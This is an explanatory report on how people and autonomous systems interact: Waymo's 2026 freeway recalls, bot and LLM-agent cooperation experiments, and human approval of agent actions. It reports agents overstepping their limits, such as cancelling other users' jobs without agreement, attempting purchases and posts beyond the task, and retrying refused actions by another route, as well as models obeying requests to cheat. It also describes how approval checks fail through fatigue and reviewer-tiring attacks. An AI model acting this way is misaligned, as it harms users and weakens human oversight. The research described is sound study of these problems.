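These figures are much less certain than those from the ring. They come from applying a fuel-use model to camera data, and Lichtlé and colleagues acknowledge that precise measurement from so much video is hard. Researchers also cannot observe the same Wednesday morning without the 100 cars. Drivers near a controlled car may also differ from those further away for reasons unrelated to the controller, such as the lane they are in. A saving near the controlled cars also does not establish how much the highway as a whole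 gained, in fuel or throughput.

The drivers on I-24 were about as passive as participants can be. Most did not know that the car ahead was part of an experiment, and they took part by following it. They did not need to understand the car, which only had to keep a sensible distance. Most of Waymo's trouble in November 2026 came from situations that required more interaction than this between people and vehicles.

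### Waymo in November 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities and provides more than half a million trips a week. Its cars had been having trouble with closed freeway lanes since the spring. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing a lane and into lanes with active construction.

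According to the filing, the software had prioritised avoiding other hazards over staying out of the zone, had failed to recognise the zone, or both. Waymo took its cars off the freeways and recalled 3,871 of them. The recall was a software update that improved how well the cars recognised construction zones and made them slow down if they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

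The problem recurred in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's later recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries.

The state regulator became involved after two incidents on consecutive days in early November. In the first, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past a police "traffic break" on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes to keep traffic behind it while workers clear the road ahead. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of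 it to slow it down.

The exact dates are unclear. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives 5 and 6 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, puts both incidents in the previous week, which would fit the three events Waymo recorded on the 9th.

On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV pointed out that the incidents had happened despite the restrictions and corrections after 18 May. To regain permission, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The order became public on 17 November.

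Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets too, although the DMV has no authority there. Freeway driving had been available in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Trips on ordinary streets continued, as did freeway tests with trained staff at the wheel.

On 19 November the company filed two recalls, which Rivers reports seem to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 cars. The recall for closed lanes has no software fix yet, so for now the remedy is to keep the cars off the freeways. The other recall concerns junctions where a person directs the traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it came after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions and something then briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo had already finished updating the software for this on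 6 November.

### The conventions the cars could not read

The cars failed on signals that human drivers handle without much thought. Drivers treat a row of cones as a boundary and don't drive through the gaps, even though a car would fit. Software that detects objects to avoid can classify those gaps as open road.

A traffic break is harder, because nothing blocks the road. Each time the patrol car moves across, it leaves a lane open behind it, and a planner that only predicts the patrol car's path may find a safe way past. That may be what happened on Interstate 280. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before first meeting one, but slowed down and stayed behind, reasoning that an officer swerving across the road with lights on probably didn't want to be passed. That response depended on guessing what the officer wanted, which a forecast of the patrol car's path does not include.

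Hand signals also have to be remembered. If an officer tells a driver to stop and a lorry then passes between them, the driver stays stopped, because the instruction still applies while the officer is out of sight. Waymo's cars had a similar problem with school buses, which put out a stop arm while children get on or off. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, on 22 September 2025 a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the arm had gone back in. Waymo updated its software, but in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, since most of the violations had come after it.

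On Interstate 280, the officer could not directly influence the car's decisions and eventually controlled it by getting in its way. This method works on any car that avoids obstacles, but it is dangerous.

### Set against the crash statistics

Potter cites Waymo's own figures, which show 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers over the miles its cars drive without anyone at the wheel. The November events don't contradict these figures, because the closed-lane incidents involved no collisions. As long as it hit nothing, a fleet could drive into construction zones every week without raising its crash rate.

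The incidents were also rare. At half a million trips a week, Waymo provided nearly 3 million between 1 October and 9 November, so eleven incidents come to about one in every 260,000 trips. Many of those trips did not use a freeway, so the rate per freeway trip was higher. There is no comparable figure for human drivers, who also stray into closed lanes, sometimes drunk and at high speed.

Still, the DMV had reason to act on rare events without injuries. Passengers and other drivers get most of the benefit from fewer crashes, while road workers, who rely on drivers respecting the cones, bear the risk when a car enters their closure. A fleet also repeats mistakes in a way that human drivers do not, because its cars run much the same software. If one car mishandles a situation, others are likely to as well, as when seven of them drove between the cones on the same day in May. For the same reason,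 one good update can correct the whole fleet.

Under rules that the California DMV announced in April 2026, local officials can keep driverless cars out of certain areas during an emergency, and police can cite the company for moving violations (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations*). An order to keep out does not depend on whether a car recognises a gesture. It would suit a fire or a flooded street better than a traffic break, which moves along the freeway with the patrol car and may last only a few minutes.

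## People's own incentives in groups with machines

What people do around machines depends partly on what they stand to gain. The controlled cars on Interstate 24 seem to have saved fuel for the drivers behind them, who had no reason to resist. A pedestrian who knows that a car will always stop, however, has a reason to step out in front of it. In laboratory games, researchers can set what people stand to gain exactly.

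### A goal that everyone shares

Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, used a puzzle in which nobody could gain at anyone else's expense. They recruited 4,000 people online for 230 sessions, each played on a network of 20 nodes. Each player controlled one node, could turn it green, orange or purple at any time, and saw only the colours of the nodes linked to it. The group succeeded when no two linked nodes had the same colour. Everyone's pay depended on how quickly the group succeeded, with a limit of five minutes.

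In 180 of the sessions, the researchers replaced three people with simple programs (bots) without telling the players. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot switched to a colour that reduced the conflicts with its neighbours, or kept its colour if no switch would help. Some bots always followed this rule, while others picked one of the three colours at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers put the bots at the three nodes with the most links, at the three with the fewest, or at random ones. This gave nine combinations of randomness and placement, with 20 sessions each.

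All-human groups solved 20 of 30 puzzles, with a median time of 232.4 seconds. Groups that had bots with 10% noise at the best-connected nodes solved 17 of 20, with a median of 103.1 seconds. None of the other eight combinations of bot noise and position differed significantly from the all-human groups.

Random choices can help because a group can get stuck even when everyone plays sensibly. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2021) gives a small example with six nodes and two colours. Suppose Ann and Ben are linked, and each has two other neighbours. Ann and Ben are both green, and the four outer players are purple. Ann has one conflict, with Ben. If she turned purple, she would have two, with her outer neighbours, so she stays green. Ben is in the same position, and the outer players have no conflicts and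 so no reason to move. The group is in a local minimum, a state that no single player can improve although a better one exists.

The players can get unstuck if Ann makes the mistake of turning purple. Her two outer neighbours then each have a conflict that they can remove by turning green, which solves the puzzle. At least one of them has to react before Ann switches back. Jones and colleagues calculated that players who start from random colours and always minimise their own conflicts get stuck in this network with probability 29/120, or about 24%.

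Too much randomness also does harm, because the bots keep disturbing parts of the network that are already right. A bot with 10% noise randomly changes colour in about 7% of its decisions, and a bot with 30% noise does so in 20%. The chance that none of the three bots makes such a change in a given 1.5 seconds is 81% at 10% noise and only 51% at 30% noise.

The bots also changed how people played. When the central bots had 10% noise, well-connected people made more random choices and people at the edge of the network made fewer. Conflicts that nobody could resolve alone became shorter, even between people with no link to a bot. Bots without noise made the people around them more rigid, and these conflicts lasted longer. Players' satisfaction with their neighbours fell as the bots became noisier.

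The main result comes from 20 sessions, and its p-value of 0.015 is above the threshold of about 0.006 that a strict correction for nine comparisons would require. Two further results make it more believable. When the researchers fixed three central nodes at colours taken from a known solution, groups did no better than with the slightly noisy bots, which knew only their neighbours' colours. Another 340 people played on 20 matched networks and were told about the bots. The bots still helped, and solution times were statistically indistinguishable from those of players who had not known about them. In this game, at least, people had nothing to gain by treating a bot differently from a person.

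### The prisoner's dilemma

Interests conflict in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that Karpus and colleagues used in a study discussed below, each point is worth two cents:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 70, 70 | 0, 100 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 100, 0 | 30, 30 |

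Each player earns 30 more by defecting, whatever the other does. If both defect for this reason, they get 30 each, although they could have had 70 each.

Repetition can change the answer. Suppose that after every round there is a probability $\delta$ of another one, and that player 2 cooperates until player 1 defects and then defects for ever. Cooperating throughout earns player 1 an expected $70/(1-\delta)$. Defecting at once earns 100 in the first round and 30 in each later one, or $100 + 30\delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperation pays at least as well when

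$$70 \ge 100(1-\delta) + 30\delta, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \delta \ge \tfrac{3}{7} \approx 0.43.$$

Two selfish players can cooperate in equilibrium if they are likely enough to meet again and each expects the other to punish defection. Defecting forever is also an equilibrium, so a machine that needs people's cooperation has to steer them towards the better one, usually within a few dozen rounds.

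*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) began by comparing 25 existing algorithms in a wide range of two-player games. S++ performed best overall. It chooses among a set of ready-made strategies and keeps an aspiration level, the average payoff it treats as achievable. It follows one strategy for several rounds and tends to stay with it if the payoff reaches that level. Otherwise it tries another, and the aspiration level moves towards what it has earned.

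S++ cooperated well with copies of itself. With people, it reached the mutually cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds, but pairs of people did not cooperate consistently in these games either. Crandall and colleagues then developed S#, a version that could send messages announcing what it intended to do and that considered its partner's proposals when choosing a strategy. Such messages are called "cheap talk" because they do not directly affect payoffs and nobody has to keep to them.

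In the final study, 66 people played three games against one another and against S#, with their partner's identity hidden. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Many players could not tell S# from a person, although S# sent more threats and people sent more praise.

Pairs of S# programs cooperated much more than pairs of people. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017), in the preprint *Cooperating with Machines*, attribute the difference to two human habits. Many people defected after cooperation had been established, which nearly always cost them money, and a sizeable share broke their promises. The researchers estimated that without these habits, pairs of people would have done almost as well as pairs of S#.

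### What changes when people know

These results don't show how people would treat a partner they knew to be a machine, because the screen hid the partner's identity. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, tested this with 698 people who played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma without exchanging messages. About half played against S++ and half against a person. In each half, the researchers told some players truthfully whether their partner was a person or a machine, and told the others the opposite.

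Averaged over what players believed about their partner, people cooperated in 46% of rounds with the bot and in 41% with a person. The bot did best when players thought it was human, because it kept cooperation steady while cooperation between people declined. Players who knew it was a bot cooperated about ten percentage points less, which eliminated its advantage.

In the first round, the label made no significant difference. From the second round on, people cooperated less with a supposed bot, whatever it had done before. The algorithm's rule probably made this worse, because its aspiration level fell when people defected, and S++ is less likely to try for mutual cooperation when that level is lower. The researchers also told 190 people who were playing a declared bot that people do better if they treat it like a human. The message did not change how they played.

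Players might hold back because they expect a machine to be selfish, or because they are happy to exploit it. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) separated these explanations in *Algorithm exploitation* with games that each person played once, against either a person or an AI agent. They told the players that the agent was being developed to reason like a human, and its choices followed human choices in each game.

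The clearest evidence comes from the Trust game. The first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player, who can then split the gains, 70 each, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. People trusted the AI agent about as often as they trusted a person (78% against 74%). But 75% of second players returned a person's trust, while only 34% returned the AI agent's. Fear of being cheated cannot explain the gap, because second players already knew they had been trusted.

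| Cooperation rate | With a person | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% (no significant difference) |

In the Stag Hunt, a player who expects the partner to cooperate earns most by cooperating too. Defecting would put the player ahead of the partner but earn the player less money. People cooperated almost as much with the agent as with a person in this game, so a wish to beat the machine does not explain the results either. They cooperated less with the agent when cooperating cost them money. Players also reported guilt about exploiting a person but not about exploiting an AI agent. This fits older negotiation experiments, which found that people trust computer agents as much as people but treat them less fairly.

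Whether this behaviour is wrong depends on who loses. Karpus and colleagues grant that exploiting a machine without feelings may often be rational. A driver who refuses to let an empty car merge delays nobody inside it. If the car has a passenger, or the machine acts for someone, that person bears the loss, and the player may not think of them. The same is true in the crossing game, where the pedestrian gains by making the people in the stopped car wait.

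*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, a later study that repeated such games, concludes that algorithm exploitation does not hold across cultures. People also seem to sort partners into "us" and "them". de Melo and Terada (2019), in *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, found that people in Japan and the United States cooperated less with machines than with humans. Giving the machine a virtual face of the participant's own ethnicity reduced the difference. When a machine with a foreign face showed joy after mutual cooperation, people cooperated with it as much as with humans. When it showed joy after exploiting them, the bias against machines returned.

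### Language models that play fair

The agents in these experiments could say little or nothing, but those in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) were built on large language models and exchanged free messages with their partners in a prisoner's dilemma. Each of the 1,152 participants played ten rounds, with a new partner every round and two exchanges of messages before each choice. The main results come from players who knew whether their partners were people or machines.

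The researchers gave the agents one of three characters. Cooperative agents aimed to help the human partner, selfish ones maximised their own payoff, and fair ones gave slightly more weight to their own interest than to the common one. People cooperated with fair agents about as much as with other people. They cooperated significantly less with the selfish agents and, more surprisingly, with the cooperative ones.

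The cooperative agents almost always cooperated and kept their promises, so defecting against them was safe and profitable. Fair agents sometimes broke a promise. Players met a new partner each round, so an agent could not punish a particular player later. But a player who met several agents of one kind could learn how that kind behaved, as people in a city learn how one company's driverless cars behave. Players with fair partners also gave the highest estimates of how often other participants cooperated, and those estimates were the best predictor of a player's own cooperation.

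Wang and colleagues report that people cooperated most with agents that broke their promises occasionally. The curve combines three kinds of agent that also differed in what they wrote and how they reasoned, so the initial rise in cooperation may have little to do with the broken promises themselves. The result is therefore not a reason to design agents that lie occasionally. The experiment does give evidence that people cooperate with a somewhat self-interested agent that is identified as a machine, which weakens the older conclusion that a machine has to hide what it is.

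### Changing who deals with whom

A bot can also affect cooperation among the people in a group. In a later experiment, *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) linked 16 people in a network for 30 rounds. In each round, a player could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents, or pay nothing. Each link is a small prisoner's dilemma in which both players gain 5 cents if both cooperate, but if only one does, that player loses 5 cents and the other gains 10.

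In groups without bots, cooperation fell from 65.1% to 36.4% over the game. Bots that always cooperated did not stop the decline, and neither did bots that punished individual defectors by copying their neighbour's last move.

Other bots cooperated and also gave their human neighbour a chance to change a link with another person. What mattered was which link they offered:

- **Cutting a link to a defector:** cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%.
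- **Making or cutting a link to anyone, at random:** it stayed level, at 67.2% and then 68.1%.
- **Making a link to a cooperator:** it fell from 69.9% to 31.7%.

The last offer attached defectors to cooperators, who then earned less and had more reason to stop cooperating. The chance to leave a defector protected cooperators and made defection less rewarding. People still made every decision, and the bots used only local information. The bots that offered to cut links also worked when players knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them. Each condition had only eight groups, whose starting cooperation rates varied by chance, but the final difference, 79% against 36%, is large.

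### Acting through a delegate

People can have a machine play for them instead of playing with one, and this may change what they ask for. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which people roll a die in private and report the result, earning one cent per pip reported. Someone who rolls a 2 and reports a 6 makes four extra cents by lying.

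In the first study, 597 people either reported ten rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways. They could write rules for what to report for each roll, choose example reports to train the machine on, some honest and some not, or set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". About 95% were honest when they reported for themselves, compared with about 75% with rules, 50% with examples and 15% with the dial. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did showed almost the same pattern.

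Köbis and colleagues explain this by how much worse it feels to ask for a lie explicitly. Someone who writes a rule such as "if I roll a 2, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the machine to work it out and avoid thinking about it. The 15% may overstate the effect somewhat, because the dial had seven settings and the researchers counted only the extreme "maximize accuracy" as honest. Participants who chose a middle setting may have wanted a compromise without a clear picture of what it would involve. The differences still remained when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of these categories.

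People now mostly delegate in ordinary language. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for human agents and for machines. They said that about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, close to the share with written rules, and there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. When told to cheat fully, about half of the human agents refused, although complying would have earned them money. The machines, which ran on GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overwhelmingly obeyed. Forceful prohibitions that named the task reduced this most, but usually did not eliminate it. These are old models, and newer ones may refuse more often. The finding about the dial does not depend on the model, because it concerns what people asked for.

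Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people behaved more prosocially when artificial agents acted for them. In this dilemma, a group must contribute enough between them to avoid a loss that would hit everyone, but each member would rather the others contributed. One difference from die-roll experiments is that a person who cheats on a die roll gains at the researcher's expense, while a person who contributes too little to the common fund may lose along with everyone else.

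Other players may also react to the delegate. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people playing economic games could let a language model make their choices. When partners could not see whether a player had delegated, players delegated 41% of decisions on average, and an index of payoffs was no lower than when partners knew they faced a person (0.71 against 0.69). Partners did not punish the choice to delegate, since they treated the model equally well whether a player had chosen to use it or the experimenters had assigned it at random.

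### One agent for everyone, or one each

When several people share an agent, it has to decide whose wishes count. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, write the problem as choosing an action $a$ that maximises a weighted sum of the users' interests:

$$\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, U_i(a)$$

Here $U_i(a)$ is how good action $a$ is for user $i$, and $w_i$ is that user's weight. The agent must also obey rules about authority and about who may see what.

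Suppose Carla and Dev share an agent that books a restaurant for them. The first restaurant is worth 10 to Carla and 2 to Dev, and the second is worth 6 to Carla and 5 to Dev. If the agent weights their interests equally, it picks the first, by 12 to 11. If it gives Dev's interests one and a half times as much weight as Carla's, it picks the second, by 13.5 to 13. Being better at booking restaurants would not help the agent determine which weights are right.

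Yang and colleagues avoided that question by fixing the rules in advance, for example that a chief executive's instruction overrides an engineer's. They then tested whether 26 models followed the rules in conversations with simulated users. Most models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, fell from 94.2% to 86.8%. Agents also tended to protect confidential data less well over several rounds of requests. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol leaked almost nothing, but it scored only 60.4 for helping people who had a right to the information. Scheduling a meeting was the hardest task, and the best model, GLM-5.3, managed it in 80.1% of cases.

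The alternative is to give each user their own agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this with having one agent, the coordinator, serve all the users. It used four simulated settings in which users' requests competed for something scarce, and users' individual agents could message one another. No real users took part, so the results concern what happened to users' requests, not how people behaved.

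In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value and the separate agents achieved 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. Agents were also less likely to act in larger teams. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, as though each had left the job to the others.

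Some agents took what they needed by stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without agreement. Agents built on the GPT and Qwen models did this 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never. Sonnet 5 also judged whether there had been agreement, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's. Runs with such takeovers usually scored higher in total than runs of the same scenario without them, though that is little help to a researcher whose job was cancelled.

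In a second setting, personal assistants placed a group's food order or booked a trip, and one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator met this request about twice as often as the separate agents did. The agents passed the request on to whichever agent placed the order in 94 to 99% of completed runs, but the message reached that agent's working context before it paid in only 47 to 67% of them. When the message had not arrived in time, the agent met the request much less often. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a technical block on payment until the agent had read its messages. With the block, 73.1% of the Opus 5 failures succeeded, compared with 45.5% when they reran the same cases unchanged.

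Messages did not help everywhere. In a simulated clinic where patients' agents competed for urgent appointments, Opus 5 agents that could leave notes in the patients' records but not message each other handled 81.0% of urgent cases properly, against 69.5% for those that could do both. Many agents offered a later date or a waiting list instead of moving a routine patient. Clear instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish before ending the call raised the success of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. So separate agents need not do worse than a coordinator if somebody has the authority to give them all the same procedure. People from different companies who use the same booking system usually have nobody with that authority.

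Some users may also not prefer the coordinator, despite its higher total. It ranks jobs by importance, so a user whose work matters least may get nothing, and might get something by sending her own agent. If enough users reason like this, they could all end up with the worse arrangement, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Paliskara and colleagues did not test what happens when one user leaves a shared agent while the others stay. A shared agent also has to hold everyone's private information, and the falling privacy scores give users some reason not to trust it.

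When representatives have to compromise, it matters how they do it. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared 764 people with 800 agents in a game about risk. Two partners each chose one of nine locations. Locations further out paid more but carried a higher chance of attack by a predator. The pair ended up at the midpoint between their choices and shared the result equally. The researchers had given the agents cautious, neutral or bold characters, so partners often disagreed.

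People and agents both moved towards their partners, so their averages look alike, but their individual steps differed. People moved more when they were further from their partner, and they responded when the partner had just given way. Agents responded to distance about a fifth as strongly as people did and showed no detectable response to the partner's last move. Among agents, the cautious partner gave up more ground, while among people the bold partner did.

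Someone who makes a concession usually expects one in return. If an agent's moves do not depend on the other side's, a person bargaining with it may give way several times before noticing. This is a guess, since Okada and colleagues paired agents only with other agents, all running on one older model, Llama 3.3.

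## The human in the loop

A system has a human in the loop if it stops at set points for a person's input or approval, as when a bargaining agent checks with its user before conceding anything. If the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, the human is on the loop. If nobody can approve or stop its actions, the human is out of the loop. Bonnie Docherty used these three categories in a 2012 Human Rights Watch report to sort weapons by how much control people have over them, and engineers now apply the categories to software too. In the hypothetical hospital, the pharmacist who approves each delivery of controlled drugs is in the loop, and the dispatcher who watches the twelve robots is on the loop. If the robots carry linen at night while nobody is at the screen, the human is out of the loop.

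*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the idea of a human in the loop to three lineages. In aviation, the person is an operator who must prevent unintended harm. In the debate about autonomous weapons, the person authorises a consequential act, such as opening fire. In machine learning, the person supplies labels or feedback from which a model learns. These jobs require, respectively, steady attention, good judgement at one moment, and many consistent answers. The user of an LLM agent may do all three with one click on "approve", which Mitchell and colleagues consider dangerous. If a developer counts approvals as evidence of good work, tired users' clicks could train agents to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

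### An approval checkpoint, step by step

Suppose the hospital replaces the program that assigns deliveries with an LLM orchestrator and several worker agents, and a ward orders morphine. An approval might go like this:

1. The orchestrator tells one worker to check the stock and another to arrange the delivery.
2. The second worker calls the tool that sends a robot to the ward with ten ampoules. The call first reaches a proxy, a program that sits between the agents and their tools.
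3. The proxy looks for a rule that covers this kind of action. The one that Yan built for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) has three rules: allow, ask and never. The strictest matching rule wins, and a call that matches no rule goes to a person. Controlled drugs come under "ask".
4. The robot waits while the pharmacist's screen shows the drug, the amount, the ward and the person who ordered it.
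5. The pharmacist approves or refuses. Some platforms also let him change the request, for instance to five ampoules. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers both options, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).
6. If he approves, the proxy passes the call on and the robot leaves. If he refuses, the worker learns of the refusal and decides what to do next.

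The worker may keep trying after a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners handle such requests, points out that agents look for another path by design, and that users need a way to rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. A pharmacist who refuses a request because the dose looks wrong could next be asked to approve sending the same dose with a porter.

Workers can also ask for help when they are unsure. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends that these requests go to the orchestrator, which decides whether to pass them on to a person. This spares the pharmacist trivial questions, but an agent then decides when to consult him.

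### What the argument for approval assumes

Putting a person in the loop is supposed to make a system safe. Agents sometimes attempt harmful actions, and a person who has to approve each risky action can prevent the harmful ones by refusing them. This works only if the person sees the relevant facts, understands them, has time to consider them, is willing to refuse, and can still stop the action.

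If each of these five conditions held 90% of the time, independently, all five would hold only $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of the time. In practice the failures cluster, because someone who is short of time also understands less and refuses less. All five would therefore hold somewhat more than 59% of the time, but least often when the person is busiest.

### Seeing the facts and understanding them

Approval requests often show what an agent will do but not what the effects will be. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents working with files, 31 of which involved uninformative approval requests. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

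The decisive fact may also lie outside the request, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) emphasises. If the pharmacist approves ten ampoules at nine, ten at eleven and ten at one, each request can look normal, and a screen that shows one delivery at a time hides that the total is far more than the ward could need.

Showing people everything the agent did doesn't solve the problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested this at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent uses a web browser and lists its steps. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent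 had not found the youth price and had estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers using different summaries. They caught 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Many who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process looked reasonable. The tasks differed between the designs, so the comparison is rough.

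The researchers then built a new interface around the list. It marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown, and linked each one to the evidence in the agent's record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
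| Average time taken when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when participants accepted a wrong answer (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Two extra correct judgements out of 48 could easily be chance, and with so few participants the gain in speed is uncertain too. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because participants became surer of answers that they should have rejected. The green check marks may have contributed, since a requirement got one whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if the record was wrong. Participants could also browse the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a real gain in accuracy.

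Understanding also depends on skills that people lose when they stop using them. In *Ironies of automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that when a machine does the routine work, its operator gets little practice, yet must take over in the difficult cases that the machine cannot handle. The operator also loses situation awareness, a grasp of what is happening in the system and what will happen next.

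*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) reports an experiment that fits this account. Thirty-six people with basic or better Python skills each did six small programming tasks with a coding agent that wrote the code. In a third of the tasks, the code had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, and in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

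Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Programming skill helped people check the agent, but they would practise programming less by using it. The study did not follow anyone over time, so it is not evidence that their skills declined.

In another third of the tasks, the checks failed visibly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after such a failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but a single success may be enough to make people relax.

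### Time, habit and the willingness to refuse

Checking takes time, and people seldom spend much on it. Participants in the Python experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. In an experiment by Yan, people who had to approve each of 18 actions took 142 seconds in total, about 8 seconds per decision. Someone directing many agents at once has even less time for each.

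Automation bias and approval fatigue both make people less likely to refuse. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and it can affect a person's first decision. Approval fatigue builds up as people receive many requests and stop paying attention to what they approve.

The largest body of data on approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of its permission requests. This figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users do reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, but a plan gives them more reasons to object than a single command does.

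Anthropic also reports a more direct test, in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced the text of one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue would produce such a decline, but most testers who saw the dangerous command early also approved it, before they had much time to tire, so fatigue cannot be the main explanation for the approvals.

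The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check. Even so, ordinary users would have to refuse requests several times as often as the testers did for approval to offer much protection.

Many users respond to frequent permission requests by turning them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks bypassed. Of the 290 reports about agents and files, 80 involved automatic approval, which some users chose to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. Attackers could also exploit this habit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out.

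People also approve actions they did not ask for. In Yan's experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant, and seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task. For example, it tried to buy a lounge pass, read private messages and post publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who decided on every action blocked these seven actions 59.6% of the time.

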